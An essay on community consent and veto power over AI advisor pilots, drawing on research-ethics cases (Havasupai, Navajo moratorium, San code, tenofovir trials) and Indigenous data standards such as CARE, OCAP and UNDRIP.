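The bioethicist Eric Juengst rejected group permission outright, at least for research on the genetics of populations. *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (Juengst 1998) calls such permission "Conceptually Confusing, Morally Hazardous, and Practically Useless" in its subtitle.

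The charge of confusion starts from the premise that geneticists really study demes, populations whose members tend to have children with one another. Nobody can identify a deme until the research has begun, so there is no one to ask for permission beforehand. With AI advisors, this problem is serious for affected communities, for the reason Goodin gave. It is also serious for the unknown writers of internet text. It is much less serious for represented communities, because the developer usually names them, as a firm does when it sells a Catholic chatbot.

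Juengst's next premise is that demes have no moral standing, so nobody could owe them a request for permission. That seems right for a statistical grouping, but many communities are more than that. *Group Risks, Risks to Groups, and Group Engagement in Genetics Research* (2007) distinguishes the harm individuals suffer as members of a group from harm to a "structured" group, which has a continuing existence, an organization and interests of its own. A church is structured in this sense, and a chatbot that misstates its teaching can harm the church itself, beyond any harm to individual believers. People with the same illness usually suffer as individuals, so a group veto is harder to defend on their behalf.

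Researchers can't ask a deme for consent, so they might ask a recognizable social group, such as a tribe, to stand in for it. Juengst argues that this unfairly exposes the group to risks from the findings. Mitchell and Happe (2000), in *Defining the Subject of Consent in DNA Research*, describe critics' related fear that merely approaching a social group for consent makes people think genes hold the group together.

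Similarly, if a developer asks one Islamic council to approve a chatbot, users may take the council's school of thought for Islam as a whole. But a chatbot sold as the voice of Islam gives that impression even without a council's approval. The developer can reduce the risk by naming the council and the school it follows. If the developer avoided every council, its own choices would still shape the chatbot's answers.

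Finally, Juengst considers prior approval useless because it can't protect the group from those risks. If one branch of a people refuses and another agrees, the published findings will still be about both. A veto over an advisor gives more protection, since it can keep a particular product off the market, but it can't stop someone else from building another one from public scriptures. Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026) mentions more than a dozen Hindu chatbots found in a quick online search.

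A refusal may still influence developers who belong to the community. The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), which the article calls Sikhism's governing body, has banned generative AI that depicts the Sikh gurus and scriptures. The Sikh designers of a chatbot called KhalsaGPT have stopped active work on it. They said they fully respected the SGPC, but they gave the risk of wrong answers on sensitive matters as their reason, so it is hard to know how much the ban contributed.

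Juengst concluded that unless geneticists stop targeting social groups or find another way to protect them, individual participants may have to protect the groups they care about, and scientists should warn them of this. That approach offers poor protection against an AI advisor, because a believer who declines to use a chatbot doesn't change the answers other users get, whereas a participant in genetic research can withhold a blood sample. Juengst's argument is strong against asking an arbitrary stand-in for permission, but much weaker against asking a body that already governs the matter in question.

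### A church, a religion, a tribe and a patient group

On questions of doctrine, the Catholic Church easily meets the Ottawa Statement's conditions. Bishops hold an office with authority over teaching, and Catholics broadly recognize that authority, including many who disagree with the bishops. The Church therefore has a good claim to stop an advisor from presenting itself as an official voice of Catholic teaching. But a bishop has no special standing to judge whether the advisor protects users' data or responds safely to someone who is suicidal, and it would be odd to let a bishop waive a test of either.

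A church can also have interests that conflict with those of users. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, which began in Nigeria, offers a chatbot called "Apostle Stephen" on its own authority. When Adam Fenton, who co-wrote the article, asked it about congregations in Coventry, it demanded his name, email address and phone number before giving any details. He declined, and the chatbot led a prayer for salvation and then asked again. Requiring the church's approval would not have prevented this, since collecting contact details probably benefited the church.

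Most religions lack a central body like the Vatican. Fenton and a colleague interviewed 28 religious leaders in the UK and found that most faith communities have flatter structures and can't easily adopt or enforce a single policy. Apart from the SGPC's ban, the only official intervention on AI they could find was the Vatican's Rome Call of 2020. No one can approve a chatbot on behalf of Hinduism, so a developer should consult several schools and publish where they disagree. A developer who wants real permission can instead build an advisor for one temple or one school of Islamic law, which, unlike the religion as a whole, may have an identifiable authority to grant it.

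The SGPC falls in between. It has an office and a rule, but only Sikhs in parts of northern India vote in its elections. A developer would have to ask Sikhs in Birmingham or Vancouver whether they accept its authority over software.

A tribe with its own government has the clearest right to refuse. In Undark's *For Vulnerable Populations, the Thorny Ethics of Genetic Data Collection* (2019), Tsosie, a Navajo researcher, calls collective consent "more culturally consistent with how tribal groups govern themselves". Even Steel's argument supports a tribe's right to refuse, at least on its own territory, because a tribal council is a lawful government whose laws researchers have to follow. Another researcher in the Undark article, de Vries, doubts that collective consent suits every group and contrasts small rural communities with large populations spread over several cities or countries.

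But a tribal government may not control all of the tribe's knowledge. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review, notes that in some communities a member may have a duty to keep certain knowledge secret even from other members. A council couldn't properly release such knowledge to a developer, and might not know that it exists. The developer would then need permission from the knowledge's custodian as well as from the council. If several tribes speak the same language, none of their governments can consent for the others.

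People with eating disorders have no government, and no organization speaks for all of them. Patients didn't elect NEDA, so if an outside developer had asked it for permission, NEDA's answer would have been one organization's informed opinion. Weijer and Emanuel's method calls for consulting these patients, since many see themselves as a community and some can describe its experience well. Sharon Maxwell pointed out the danger in Tessa's advice, and she didn't need a mandate from other patients to do so.

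Patients could create an authority to speak for them. Gallo and colleagues accept that a gatekeeper may decide for people who have freely authorized it, so the members of a patient forum could elect a panel and give it power over a pilot. The panel would speak only for those who took part in the election, not for people too ill to vote or for those who don't yet know they have the illness, who may be the most likely to trust a chatbot.

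### Dissenters, internal minorities and elites

A recognized leader can still be wrong about what members want. *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model* (Ogunrin, 2026) is about biobanks, which store blood and tissue for later research. Ogunrin interviewed 30 medical researchers and four community leaders in a Yoruba community in southwest Nigeria, and held 15 focus groups with 50 other residents. One question was whether approval by the Oba, the community's ruler, counts as consent for everyone else.

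Twenty-four of the 30 researchers, three of the four leaders and 60% of the focus-group participants thought that individuals remained free to decide even if the ruler had approved. One leader said that the Oba "does not give consent for the people". But among ordinary residents, a majority held this view only in the 18 to 30 age group. Most older adults seem to have thought that the ruler's approval was enough.

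The people who disagreed had a point about practice. Six researchers expected residents to agree, out of respect and trust, to whatever their leaders had approved, which would make individual consent a formality. Another leader said that people would let researchers reuse their blood if the king approved. This is a problem for recommendation 9, which relies on individual consent as a second safeguard after the gatekeeper's permission. If members treat that permission as proof of safety, few will look at the risks themselves.

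The leaders also misjudged part of the community. They expected residents to want researchers to ask for consent again or offer a choice of uses. The young people did want to be asked again, but most of the older adults were happy to let researchers reuse their samples with few or no conditions. The study covers only one community and four leaders, and Ogunrin recruited the residents from people attending a research facility, who may trust researchers more than their neighbors do. Still, it gives a reason to ask members directly rather than rely on a leader's account of their wishes.

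How a developer asks residents matters too. For *A qualitative study using traditional community assemblies to investigate community perspectives*, Vreeman, Kamaara and colleagues (2012) held two public assemblies with 108 people in western Kenya. The participants wanted the community to have a larger role in decisions about research, especially research on children. But 79 of them were men and 46 were village elders. Chiefs had called the assemblies, and the elders had passed on the invitations. Many of the people who endorsed community consent were therefore likely to be the ones giving it. Other residents may have agreed with them, but the assemblies were a poor way to find out.

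Elite capture, in which a few powerful members take over a benefit or power meant for the whole group, can start this way. They may do so in good faith. A committee of senior men could approve a religious advisor's answers on marriage without noticing what those answers would mean for a woman with a violent husband. At one of the Kenyan assemblies, a woman said she feared that researchers would come to her house and reveal her secrets to her husband and children. Ogunrin held separate focus groups for men and women so that women could speak more freely, and a developer could do the same when collecting test questions.

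Separate sessions won't help if the leaders can delete the results. An advisor on Catholic doctrine has to report what the Church teaches, even if a gay Catholic and a bishop disagree about what it should teach. But the bishop's authority over doctrine doesn't settle whether an answer drives a gay teenager to despair. A gatekeeper should be able to refuse a system on the community's behalf, but not to waive the safety tests that protect particular members. Those members should be able to write such tests and report failures directly to whoever controls the release.

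A refusal can hurt members as well. *The value of communities and their consent* (Al, 2021) defends community consent but acknowledges that leaders who withhold it can shut willing members out of research. With AI advisors, how serious this is depends on what else is available. A Catholic whose bishops reject one chatbot can ask another, or a priest. But if a council rejects the only tool that teaches its language, members who live far from any fluent speaker may lose their best chance to learn it. Those members are also the least likely to have taken part in the decision.

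## Community consent in research ethics

Medical researchers have debated since the 1990s whether research on a community's members should require the community's consent. Some communities have won the power to refuse research, while others have only been able to protest, so research ethics offers examples of most of the arrangements a community might want for an AI pilot.

### Ethics review and participatory research

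In the United States, before research on people can begin, an ethics committee at the researchers' institution, known as an institutional review board, normally has to approve the written plan of the study (the protocol). Each participant then normally has to give informed consent, but the researchers don't have to ask the community that the participants belong to.

In the early 1990s, researchers gave pregnant women in poor countries low doses of the HIV drug AZT to find out whether a cheaper treatment would protect their babies. The trials set off a long dispute about exploitation, and bioethicists including Weijer and Emanuel later called for communities to take part in decisions about such research. *Assuring Adequate Protections in International Health Research* (Buchanan et al., 2008) describes gaps in the two standard protections, consent forms and review boards. A consent form can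 satisfy the law even if the person signing it doesn't understand the study, and many languages have no word for "placebo" or "hypothesis". A review board typically has one outside community member among 10 to 12 researchers from the institution. When a new treatment could affect a whole community, the risk also falls on people who didn't sign a consent form.

Buchanan also points out that US review boards get their authority from the conditions on federal funding. Privately funded research is outside that authority, though the government does check studies that support an application to sell a drug or device. A company that pays for its own chatbot pilot would therefore usually not need ethics approval.

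*Good participatory practice guidelines for biomedical HIV prevention trials* (2011), published by the UN's program on HIV and AIDS (UNAIDS), describes community-based participatory research as an approach in which community members share control over every aspect of a study as equals. They help to choose the question, design the methods and interpret the results, so the approach is a form of co-design. An ethics board, by contrast, judges whether a protocol that other people wrote has acceptable risks. It can reject a harmful study, but it won't usually replace a harmless, useless one with a study the community wanted.

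Another layer of review could slow research on the diseases of poor countries, which already get a small share of research funding. Buchanan answers that community oversight builds trust, which makes people more willing to volunteer. That is plausible, but it depends on whether people trust the board that reviews research on their behalf.

### The Havasupai blood samples

In 1990, members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in Arizona, began giving DNA samples to university researchers, hoping for clues to the tribe's high rate of diabetes. In 2003 they discovered that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration, according to Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities*. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member and the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit that followed, said the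 research "calls into question our creation and religious beliefs" (*ABOR settles lawsuit with Havasupai tribe over blood samples*, The State Press, 2010).

*Indian tribe wins fight to limit* (2010) reports that the geneticist responsible said she had permission for wider genetic studies. A trial court dismissed the tribe's 2004 suit, an appeals court reinstated it, and the parties settled in April 2010 without a court deciding whether she was right. Arizona's Board of Regents, which governs the university, agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, return the samples and apologize. Accounts of the other terms differ. Phoenix New Times, in *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case*, reports that the terms included funding from the defendants for a high school, a medical center and scholarships, whereas Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends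 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) mentions only an agreement to collaborate on health, education, economic development and engineering.

If every donor had signed a form that plainly allowed research on migration, the geneticist would have faced no legal liability, but the tribe would still have had much the same complaint. A finding about where the Havasupai came from concerns all of them, including those who never gave blood, and individual donors had no authority to accept it on behalf of the rest. Returning the samples also couldn't undo the studies.

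### The Navajo moratorium on genetic research

In April 2002, before the Havasupai learned what had been done with their blood, a committee of the Navajo Nation's government imposed a moratorium on genetic studies within its jurisdiction until the Navajo Nation Council amended the research code. In *Weaving the Strands of Life (Iiná Bitł’ool)*, Begay, Garrison and colleagues (2020) describe the long consultations behind this decision, which involved tribal leaders, traditional healers and Navajo people with scientific training. Many of them worried that the Nation had no policy for judging genetic protocols that might conflict with Navajo values. The government thus vetoed a whole class of studies that it didn't yet feel able to assess one at a time.

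Begay and colleagues then searched for every genetic study of Navajo people published between 1925 and 2018. They found 79, involving 13,355 people. Twenty-five of the studies appeared after the moratorium, seven on bacteria or viruses and the rest on human genetics. Of those 25, only seven mentioned approval from both the tribe and a university, while ten mentioned only a university's approval and eight mentioned no approval.

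These figures don't prove anyone broke the rule. The moratorium covers tribal members who live on the Navajo Nation, so researchers can still recruit Navajo people in cities or reuse samples from before 2002. Of the 79 studies, 16 collected samples only outside the Nation and 19 drew on existing data or samples. Begay and colleagues believe the moratorium deterred research and protected people, but a count of published papers can't show how many studies never started. Several of these researchers also sat on the Navajo review board, so they were partly assessing their own institution.

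About 15 years after the moratorium began, Navajo leaders, researchers and medicine men at a workshop in Albuquerque largely agreed that the Nation should allow genetic research, according to Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research*. Yet the moratorium was still in place in mid-2025, when Lammert (2025) called it "long-standing" in *Photo Highlights*. Diné College's *Voices of the Diné Summit Spotlights Genetic Research and Indigenous Health* (2025) describes Navajo leaders as still exploring a policy to replace it. The moratorium was meant to last until the Nation had written better rules, but it has lasted more than two decades and delayed any medical benefits of the research.

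### A protocol's path through the Navajo review board

The Navajo Nation has had its own review board for other research on people since 1996. The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board's *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators* divide the process into twelve phases, and the first two come before the board sees an application. In those phases, the researcher must get resolutions of support from local chapters, school boards or health boards where the study would take place, and a tribal program's written agreement to be a partner.

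Staff then check that the application is complete, and board members get two weeks to read it. The researcher has ten minutes to present the study, answers questions and leaves the room while the board decides. Members may ask an outside expert for advice before deciding. If they approve, the researcher waits a month for a permit, which lasts one year.

Researchers give up a good deal of control under these arrangements. The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board's *IRB Research Protocol Application* (2025) requires them to certify that all the data belong to the Navajo Nation and that they understand there is no expedited review. They must also promise to report any harm immediately, file quarterly reports, and wait for the board's approval before changing their procedures. If the Havasupai had had such rules, a diabetes researcher who wanted to study migration would have needed to return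 and ask for permission.

The board keeps its power after the data are collected. The researcher presents preliminary findings to the board and then goes through the data with the partner program, whose staff can add their own interpretations to the report. The board must approve the final report and the plan for sharing it. If the researcher wants to publish, members comment on the manuscript, the researcher revises it, and publication needs five votes in favor, not counting the chair's. The researcher must also present the findings to all the local bodies that supported the study at the start, and hand over the data.

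The board's vote on publication gives the community more control than most AI proposals do, and it is the part most open to abuse. The board can use it to catch a misreading or protect sacred knowledge. A board could also use it to suppress a finding that embarrassed a tribal clinic, though researchers would find that harder to accept after presenting the results around the Nation. In an AI pilot, a community body should probably be able to correct a developer's interpretation of the results, but not hide failures that endanger users.

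### The San Code of Research Ethics

The San, Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, had similar experiences. In the South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017), they complain of geneticists who avoided their leaders, researchers who photographed breastfeeding mothers, and one who published a biased paper based on leading questions to young San trainees. San leaders launched the code in Cape Town on March 2, 2017, according to GroundUp's *San Council launches code of ethics for researchers*.

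The San code of research ethics is based on respect, honesty, justice and fairness, and care. Researchers must approach the San before starting and accept their input at every stage. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped write the code, asked researchers to come in through the door and not the window. They must also use clear rather than academic language, disclose their funding and any change of purpose, and discuss how the study will benefit the community. Benefits can be jobs for translators or training in research rather than money. The San Council manages a protocol that covers each step from a jointly designed idea to approval and publication.

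The San, in turn, promise to deal fairly with researchers and to manage the process "as their resources allow", acknowledging that a small body may be slow.

The San code differs from the Navajo system mainly in enforcement, because it doesn't invoke any statute or permit. It mentions dispute resolution, a possible "black book" of unethical researchers, and refusing to work with an institution whose staff break the rules. These sanctions can hurt a university that wants to come back, but they would do little to anyone who already has the data and doesn't need the San again, including many AI developers.

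### The HIV trials in Cambodia and Cameroon

Tenofovir was already a licensed HIV treatment in 2004, when researchers began testing whether a daily pill could keep uninfected people from catching the virus. They planned to recruit people at high risk, mostly sex workers. In Cambodia, the Women's Network for Unity, a sex workers' organization, objected to experiments on women from poor countries. Its demands included 30 to 40 years of medical insurance against side effects, according to *Media reporting of tenofovir trials in Cambodia and Cameroon*. Prime Minister Hun Sen stopped the trial before it began. He did so in July 2004 according to Singh and Mills (2005), in *The Abandoned Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV*, but in August according to Forbes (2006), in *Moving Toward Assured Access to Treatment in Microbicide Trials*.

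Cameroon's trial had already enrolled 400 women when the health ministry suspended it in February 2005. Activists had alleged that the trial had only five counselors for all the women and that the investigators were letting them become infected with HIV. A ministry inquiry found that, contrary to rumor, nobody had injected participants with the virus, and it recommended letting the trial resume once the sponsor fixed some administrative problems. The trial never resumed, and the site closed that September.

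In both countries the government could veto the trial, while communities could only protest, which is a poor way to get a protocol changed. Singh and Mills note that Act Up–Paris, which led protests against both trials, supported tenofovir research in general but objected to how these trials worked. The power to require better care for participants would have addressed that complaint better than stopping the trials completely.

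### What the closures cost

The Cameroon site was part of a larger trial that also had sites in Ghana and Nigeria, reported in *Tenofovir Disoproxil Fumarate for Prevention of HIV Infection in Women* (Peterson, Taylor and colleagues, 2007). The researchers had planned to follow 1,200 women for a year and expected about 30 infections, enough for a 90% chance of confirming a large effect. They enrolled 936 and recorded eight infections while participants were on the study pills, two in the tenofovir group and six in the placebo group. The confidence interval for the drug's effect ran from a 97% reduction in risk to a 93% increase, so the trial couldn't show whether the drug worked.

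The protests weren't the only cause. The sponsor itself closed the Nigerian site because staff repeatedly failed to follow the protocol. Infections were also rarer than expected. Even if every site had finished, the planned follow-up would have totaled roughly 1,080 person-years after allowing for dropouts, with only about 18 infections at the observed rate, so the trial would probably have fallen short of its target.

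The Cambodian trial produced no data. In Cameroon, six more women became infected after the pills stopped, four of them from the tenofovir group. Six cases are too few to blame on the suspension, but halting a trial has risks for participants too.

### Would earlier involvement have prevented them?

Singh and Mills thought that a genuine attempt to address activists' concerns "may have averted the trial closures". They also reported that the investigators replied that they had involved advocacy groups in the design and had done preliminary research with the West African participants.

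*HIV prevention clinical trials' community engagement guidelines* (Folayan and Peterson, 2020) gives a less flattering account, based on 62 interviews between 2005 and 2011. It reports that local organizations wrote letters, asked for meetings and raised specific problems early on. They wanted female condoms, guaranteed treatment for women who became infected, care for injuries caused by the trial, and clearer consent forms. In Nigeria, most participants believed that the pill would protect them, because they didn't know what a placebo was. The groups went to allies abroad and the press only after researchers had ignored or rejected their requests. Folayan's own organization was one of the Nigerian critics, so the account comes partly from someone involved in the dispute. PATH's *Preventing Prevention Trial Failures* (2009), also based on extensive interviews, warns that people's versions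 of the events are often incompatible.

In a roughly comparable case in Thailand, activists made similar complaints about a tenofovir trial among people who inject drugs. The investigators amended the protocol to give participants access to harm-reduction programs, and the trial didn't close early. This is only one case, and Thai politics may explain the outcome as well as the amendment does. Still, the accounts together suggest that more meetings alone wouldn't have saved the other trials, because local groups had already spoken up but had no way to make the researchers respond. Some demands, such as decades of insurance, might have been too expensive for any sponsor to accept.

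### Good Participatory Practice and advisory boards

After the closures, UNAIDS and AVAC, an HIV prevention advocacy group, published the Good Participatory Practice guidelines in 2007 and revised them in 2011. The guidelines cover 16 topics, from preliminary research in the area to access to the product after the trial. Under the guidelines, research teams should involve local people in planning, negotiate how much say each group will have, budget for this work, and record every recommendation and their response to it. Others have since adapted the guidelines to research on tuberculosis and COVID-19, according to AVAC's *Good Participatory Practice (GPP) Guidelines*.

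UNAIDS says that communities have a right to "support or refuse" research in their area. But the body it describes in most detail is the community advisory board, a panel of local people who meet regularly with the research team. These boards can object to a trial but can't stop it, and their funding often comes from the trial site or research network they advise. Folayan and Peterson argue that the UNAIDS guidelines leave the underlying inequality in place and can even give researchers more power, because researchers interpret what good engagement means.

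The arrangements give communities very different powers:

| Arrangement | Can the community stop the study? | Can it control new uses of the data? | Can it control publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ethics review | No, the institution's board decides | No | No |
| Community advisory board | No, it advises | No, it advises | No, it advises |
| Participatory research | Shared with the researchers | Shared | Shared |
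| San code | Yes, by refusing to cooperate | Only while researchers need its cooperation | Part of the San Council's process, without a permit system behind it |
| Navajo review board | Yes, by refusing a permit | Yes, the Nation owns the data | Yes, by a vote |

Advisory boards can change a research protocol. AVAC's *Embedding Good Participatory Practice in PURPOSE 1* (2026) describes a trial in South Africa and Uganda of lenacapavir, a long-acting injection that prevents HIV. A community group received the protocol before the study began and pressed the manufacturer, Gilead, to include more people. Its advocacy helped change the protocol so that adolescents could enroll and women who became pregnant could stay in the trial if they consented again. The trial could then collect evidence on people whom researchers often exclude. Gilead disbanded the group after the results came out, although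 decisions about prices and licensing were still to come. Members wanted to continue but could not require Gilead to keep the group.

AVAC co-wrote the guidelines and had staff in the group, so it isn't a neutral judge. AVAC also didn't compare the trial with a similar one that had no such group, and Gilead might have made the changes anyway. Researchers could learn more by using the records required under the guidelines to count how many requests changed the protocol. To find out whether boards improve enrollment or reduce harm, they would have to compare sites whose boards have different powers, preferably assigned at random.

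### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

In a February 2026 talk, Tsosie, a Navajo researcher who has defended collective consent, argued that Indigenous research governance could offer lessons for AI governance. *Indigenous Data Governance Offers a Model for AI and Genomics Accountability* (2026) summarizes the questions Tsosie wants institutions to ask, such as what the community gets from the work and who controls the findings. Tsosie's AI example was the water that data centers use, so extending the argument to pilot tests of AI advisors requires separate justification.

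The comparison with medical research holds best for harm to groups, since a misleading chatbot can hurt members who took no part, as the migration research did. It also holds for reuse, since someone who recorded stories for a dictionary hasn't agreed to a chatbot that speaks in their grandmother's dialect. The Navajo rule of asking again before each change would suit that case well. Developers, like medical researchers, also know far more about the study than the people it affects, and they usually choose what to measure.

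The comparison is weaker for consent. Before a pilot begins, an AI test may consist of software answering a list of questions, with no participants who could agree or withdraw. The pilot's users can each consent, but bystanders, such as the tenants of a landlord who uses the advisor, can't. A community can stop a medical trial by refusing to take part, but refusing gives it little power over an AI developer.

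Arizona's regents could return the blood samples, but a developer can't recall every copy of a model it has released for download. A community's permission therefore matters most before the developer shares the data or releases the model.

AI advisors also change much more often than trial protocols do. The Navajo board can review each amendment because researchers propose relatively few. At one stage, Magisterium AI's library was growing by about 1,200 documents a month, too many for a volunteer board to vote on individually. A board could instead vote on major changes and check samples of the rest. One-year permits like the Navajo board's would be easier to apply to AI advisors, since each renewal could prompt a new test.

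In one respect, a veto should be less disruptive in AI testing than in medicine. When Cameroon stopped its trial, the researchers lost months of follow-up that they could never recover. A developer whose pilot stops can save the system and run the same test questions again the next day, although users who relied on the advisor would be without it in the meantime.

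## What the CARE principles ask of model testing

The Navajo Nation's rule that it owns all data from research on its people is an example of Indigenous data sovereignty. The term "data sovereignty" comes from cloud computing, where it means that data are subject to the law of the country where they are stored. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the Indigenous version puts data under the laws and protocols of the nation they come from, wherever they are stored. The movement's main international standard is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which Hudson helped to write. These principles are about data, so applying them to the testing of an AI advisor requires some inference.

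### Why open data needed another standard

Maui Hudson, of the University of Waikato in New Zealand, and Stephanie Russo Carroll, of the University of Arizona, led the workshop that drafted CARE in Gaborone, Botswana, on November 8, 2018. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the text in September 2019 as *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. The Alliance names thirteen drafters, nearly all from universities or research organizations, so CARE is the work of researchers rather than a treaty that Indigenous governments negotiated.

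The drafters were responding to the open-data movement, whose best-known standard is FAIR. Under FAIR, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (so that different software can read them) and reusable. These are all properties of the data, so a collection of recordings can meet all four even if the speakers never agreed to share it. The drafters objected that such standards encourage sharing but don't account for history and differences in power. They meant CARE to complement FAIR.

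CARE defines Indigenous data broadly to include a people's languages, knowledge and cultural heritage, as well as whatever governments and institutions have collected about the people and its territory. A set of folk tales, a dictionary and a hospital's statistics could all count.

### From data to tests

Each of the four principles has three parts. The text doesn't mention AI models, so everything in the right-hand column of the table is inference.

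| Part | What the text asks for data | What would follow for a model test (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Inclusive development | Institutions actively help Indigenous nations use and reuse data | The community keeps the test set and can try it on other models |
| C2: Better governance | Data improve the planning and evaluation of services | Results are detailed enough for a school or clinic to decide whether to use the advisor |
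| C3: Equitable outcomes | Communities share fairly in any value that comes from their data | The pilot measures who benefits, and a release agreement shares the income |
| A1: Rights and interests | Peoples have a right to free, prior and informed consent in the collection and use of data | The developer needs consent to build a test from community material, and perhaps to release a model trained on it |
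| A2: Data for governance | Communities can get data that help them govern themselves | The community sees the full results, including each wrong answer |
| A3: Governance of data | Peoples write their own protocols and lead decisions on access | The community decides who may see or reuse the questions |
| R1: Positive relationships | Data users respect the community's dignity, and the community defines what a good relationship is | The developer discusses its reading of the results with the community before publishing it |
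| R2: Capability | Data users help to build local skills, jobs and infrastructure | The developer pays and trains members to write and score tests |
| R3: Languages and worldviews | Resources go to data grounded in Indigenous languages and experience | Speakers write questions in their language instead of translating an English test |
| E1: Less harm, more benefit | Assessments of harm and benefit take the perspective of the people the data relate to | Community judges decide which answers are harmful and which errors block release |
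| E2: Justice | Processes address imbalances of power and include community representatives | Representatives sit on the body that decides on release |
| E3: Future use | Governance considers later uses and harms, and records accompanying the data state their origin, purpose and limits | Major updates trigger a new test, and a label on the test set forbids training on it |

E1 is the easiest to extend from data to model testing. Much of the harm from badly chosen data would show up in a model's answers, so a rule about whose perspective counts in judging data applies fairly naturally to judging answers. But the word "perspective" leaves a loophole, because a developer could claim to have imagined the community's perspective without letting any member score an answer. E1 also rules out data that portray a people in terms of deficit, which could cause difficulty when a health advisor has to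 mention a high rate of diabetes. Community judges would have to distinguish insulting answers from accurate but unwelcome ones.

A1 matters most for a veto, but it is harder to extend to models. Training a model on recordings is plainly a use of them. Whether releasing the model is a further use depends on the model. Releasing a speech system that imitates the recorded voices is hard to describe as anything else. The case is much weaker for a general model trained on a few pages about a people among billions of others. If releasing that model counted as a further use, every people mentioned on the internet could block every general model. A1 therefore gives a reasonable basis for a veto over an advisor built mainly from one people's material, but not over everything that concerns that people.

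A test set can be Indigenous data. When elders write 300 questions with correct answers, they create a new record of their knowledge. A developer who gets the whole list can train on it, which would put that knowledge in the model and raise its score without making it better on questions the elders didn't ask. A3 and E3 give a community grounds to keep its questions private, which careful testers would want anyway. But the responsibility principle calls for openly available evidence of how data users have supported the community. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scores and a few sample questions and keep the rest private.

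Under A2, the hypothetical community that writes questions but never sees the results would have a claim to those results, though not to any particular pass mark.

### OCAP and physical control

CARE drew on an older Canadian standard, OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. FNIGC's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* (2022) traces it to a 1998 meeting of a committee that was planning a national health survey of First Nations. FNIGC is the First Nations Information Governance Centre, a nonprofit that First Nations chiefs mandated. The committee's guidelines were originally just "OCA", and it added possession later. The four terms mean:

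- **Ownership:** a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information.
- **Control:** First Nations may seek control over every stage of research that affects them, including planning and review.
- **Access:** they can get information about themselves wherever it is, and decide who else may have it.
- **Possession:** they physically hold the data.

OCAP's control principle comes closer to covering evaluation than anything in CARE, because it applies to every stage of research, which presumably includes deciding what to measure and whether the results are good enough. But its wording gives First Nations only the right to "seek" control, and a researcher could still say no. FNIGC's *Understanding OCAP®* is firmer about data collection in First Nations communities, giving First Nations sole control over it.

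Possession makes the other three enforceable. A developer who has to use the recordings on the community's server has less opportunity to break a promise about them than one who has a copy. For a test, possession would mean keeping the questions on the community's own computer. This only works fully if the model runs there too, because a developer who runs the model on its own servers can save every question. A small model can run locally, but the owner of a large commercial one is unlikely to hand over a copy, so the community would have to rely on a contract.

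Some Indigenous developers already design tools that keep data in the community's possession. At a July 2026 gathering in Montreal, participants in a training program presented tools meant to run inside the communities they serve, with no data leaving the network, according to BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*. The tools included a dental-care app that stores health data locally and a platform for schoolteachers.

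FNIGC describes OCAP as specific to First Nations rather than to Indigenous peoples generally, and as neither a doctrine nor a prescription. Each Nation applies it according to its own protocols, so a developer can't assume that meeting the standard for one Nation meets it for all.

### What the UN Declaration says about consent

CARE takes its idea of consent from the United Nations (2007) Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Article 3 gives Indigenous peoples the right to self-determination, meaning they freely decide their political status and development. Several later articles require free, prior and informed consent, in two different ways.

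Article 10 forbids relocating an Indigenous people without its consent, and Article 29 requires states to ensure that no one stores hazardous materials on its land without that consent. Articles 19 and 32 are softer, requiring states to consult and cooperate in good faith "in order to obtain" consent before they adopt laws or administrative measures that may affect a people, or approve projects on its land. The text doesn't specify what happens if a state consults in good faith and the people still refuses.

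None of these articles clearly covers an AI advisor. Article 31, which covers oral traditions and literatures, gives peoples the right to control their cultural heritage but doesn't mention consent. Article 11 requires states to provide redress for cultural, intellectual, religious or spiritual property taken without consent, which helps only after the taking. Article 19 might apply if a health ministry adopted a chatbot for an Indigenous people, since that is arguably an administrative measure. It wouldn't apply to a private firm's launch, because the duty falls on states.

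UN experts have tried to close that gap. In *ONU publica diretrizes sobre consentimento livre, prévio e informado de povos indígenas*, Levi (2026) reported in July that the UN's working group on business and human rights had issued detailed guidance on consent in business activities. The guidance treats consent as an expression of self-determination and distinguishes it from prior consultation.

### Whether consent amounts to a veto

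The strong reading starts from self-determination. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, derives a right to say yes or no from that principle in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018). It argues that even "consult and cooperate" entitles a people to influence the outcome, not merely to have its views heard. It describes consent as a process that runs from planning to follow-up, in which peoples should be free to help define the methods, timelines and evaluations of the consultation. This passage isn't about software, but it is about as close as the UN's general guidance comes to co-designed testing. The Expert Mechanism also holds that only a people, not its individual members, can exercise this right, so hiring one fluent speaker to approve a language tool doesn't give a developer the people's consent.

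The weak reading takes the words "in order to obtain" to mean that states must sincerely seek consent but don't always have to get it. Torys' *The Principles of Free, Prior and Informed Consent* (2016) cites a UN Special Rapporteur on Indigenous rights, who emphasized that the duty to consult should not be regarded as giving peoples a "veto power". The rapporteur saw the aim as keeping either party from imposing its will on the other. Governments like to quote the veto remark, but that aim also counts against a government that goes ahead over a people's objection. According to IRPP's *Indigenous Consent and Natural Resource Extraction*, states such as Canada prefer a procedural reading because they fear a veto over resource development.

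A Canadian court has held that consent is not a veto, although the word "without" in Article 29 suggests that it is. The Kebaowek First Nation challenged a nuclear regulator's 2024 approval of a waste landfill in Ontario, on what it said was its traditional territory. The Federal Court quashed the approval in 2025 but described consent as a "right to a robust process", as Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025) reports. Mondaq's *UNDRIP at the Federal Court* objected that the court had reduced consent to better consultation.

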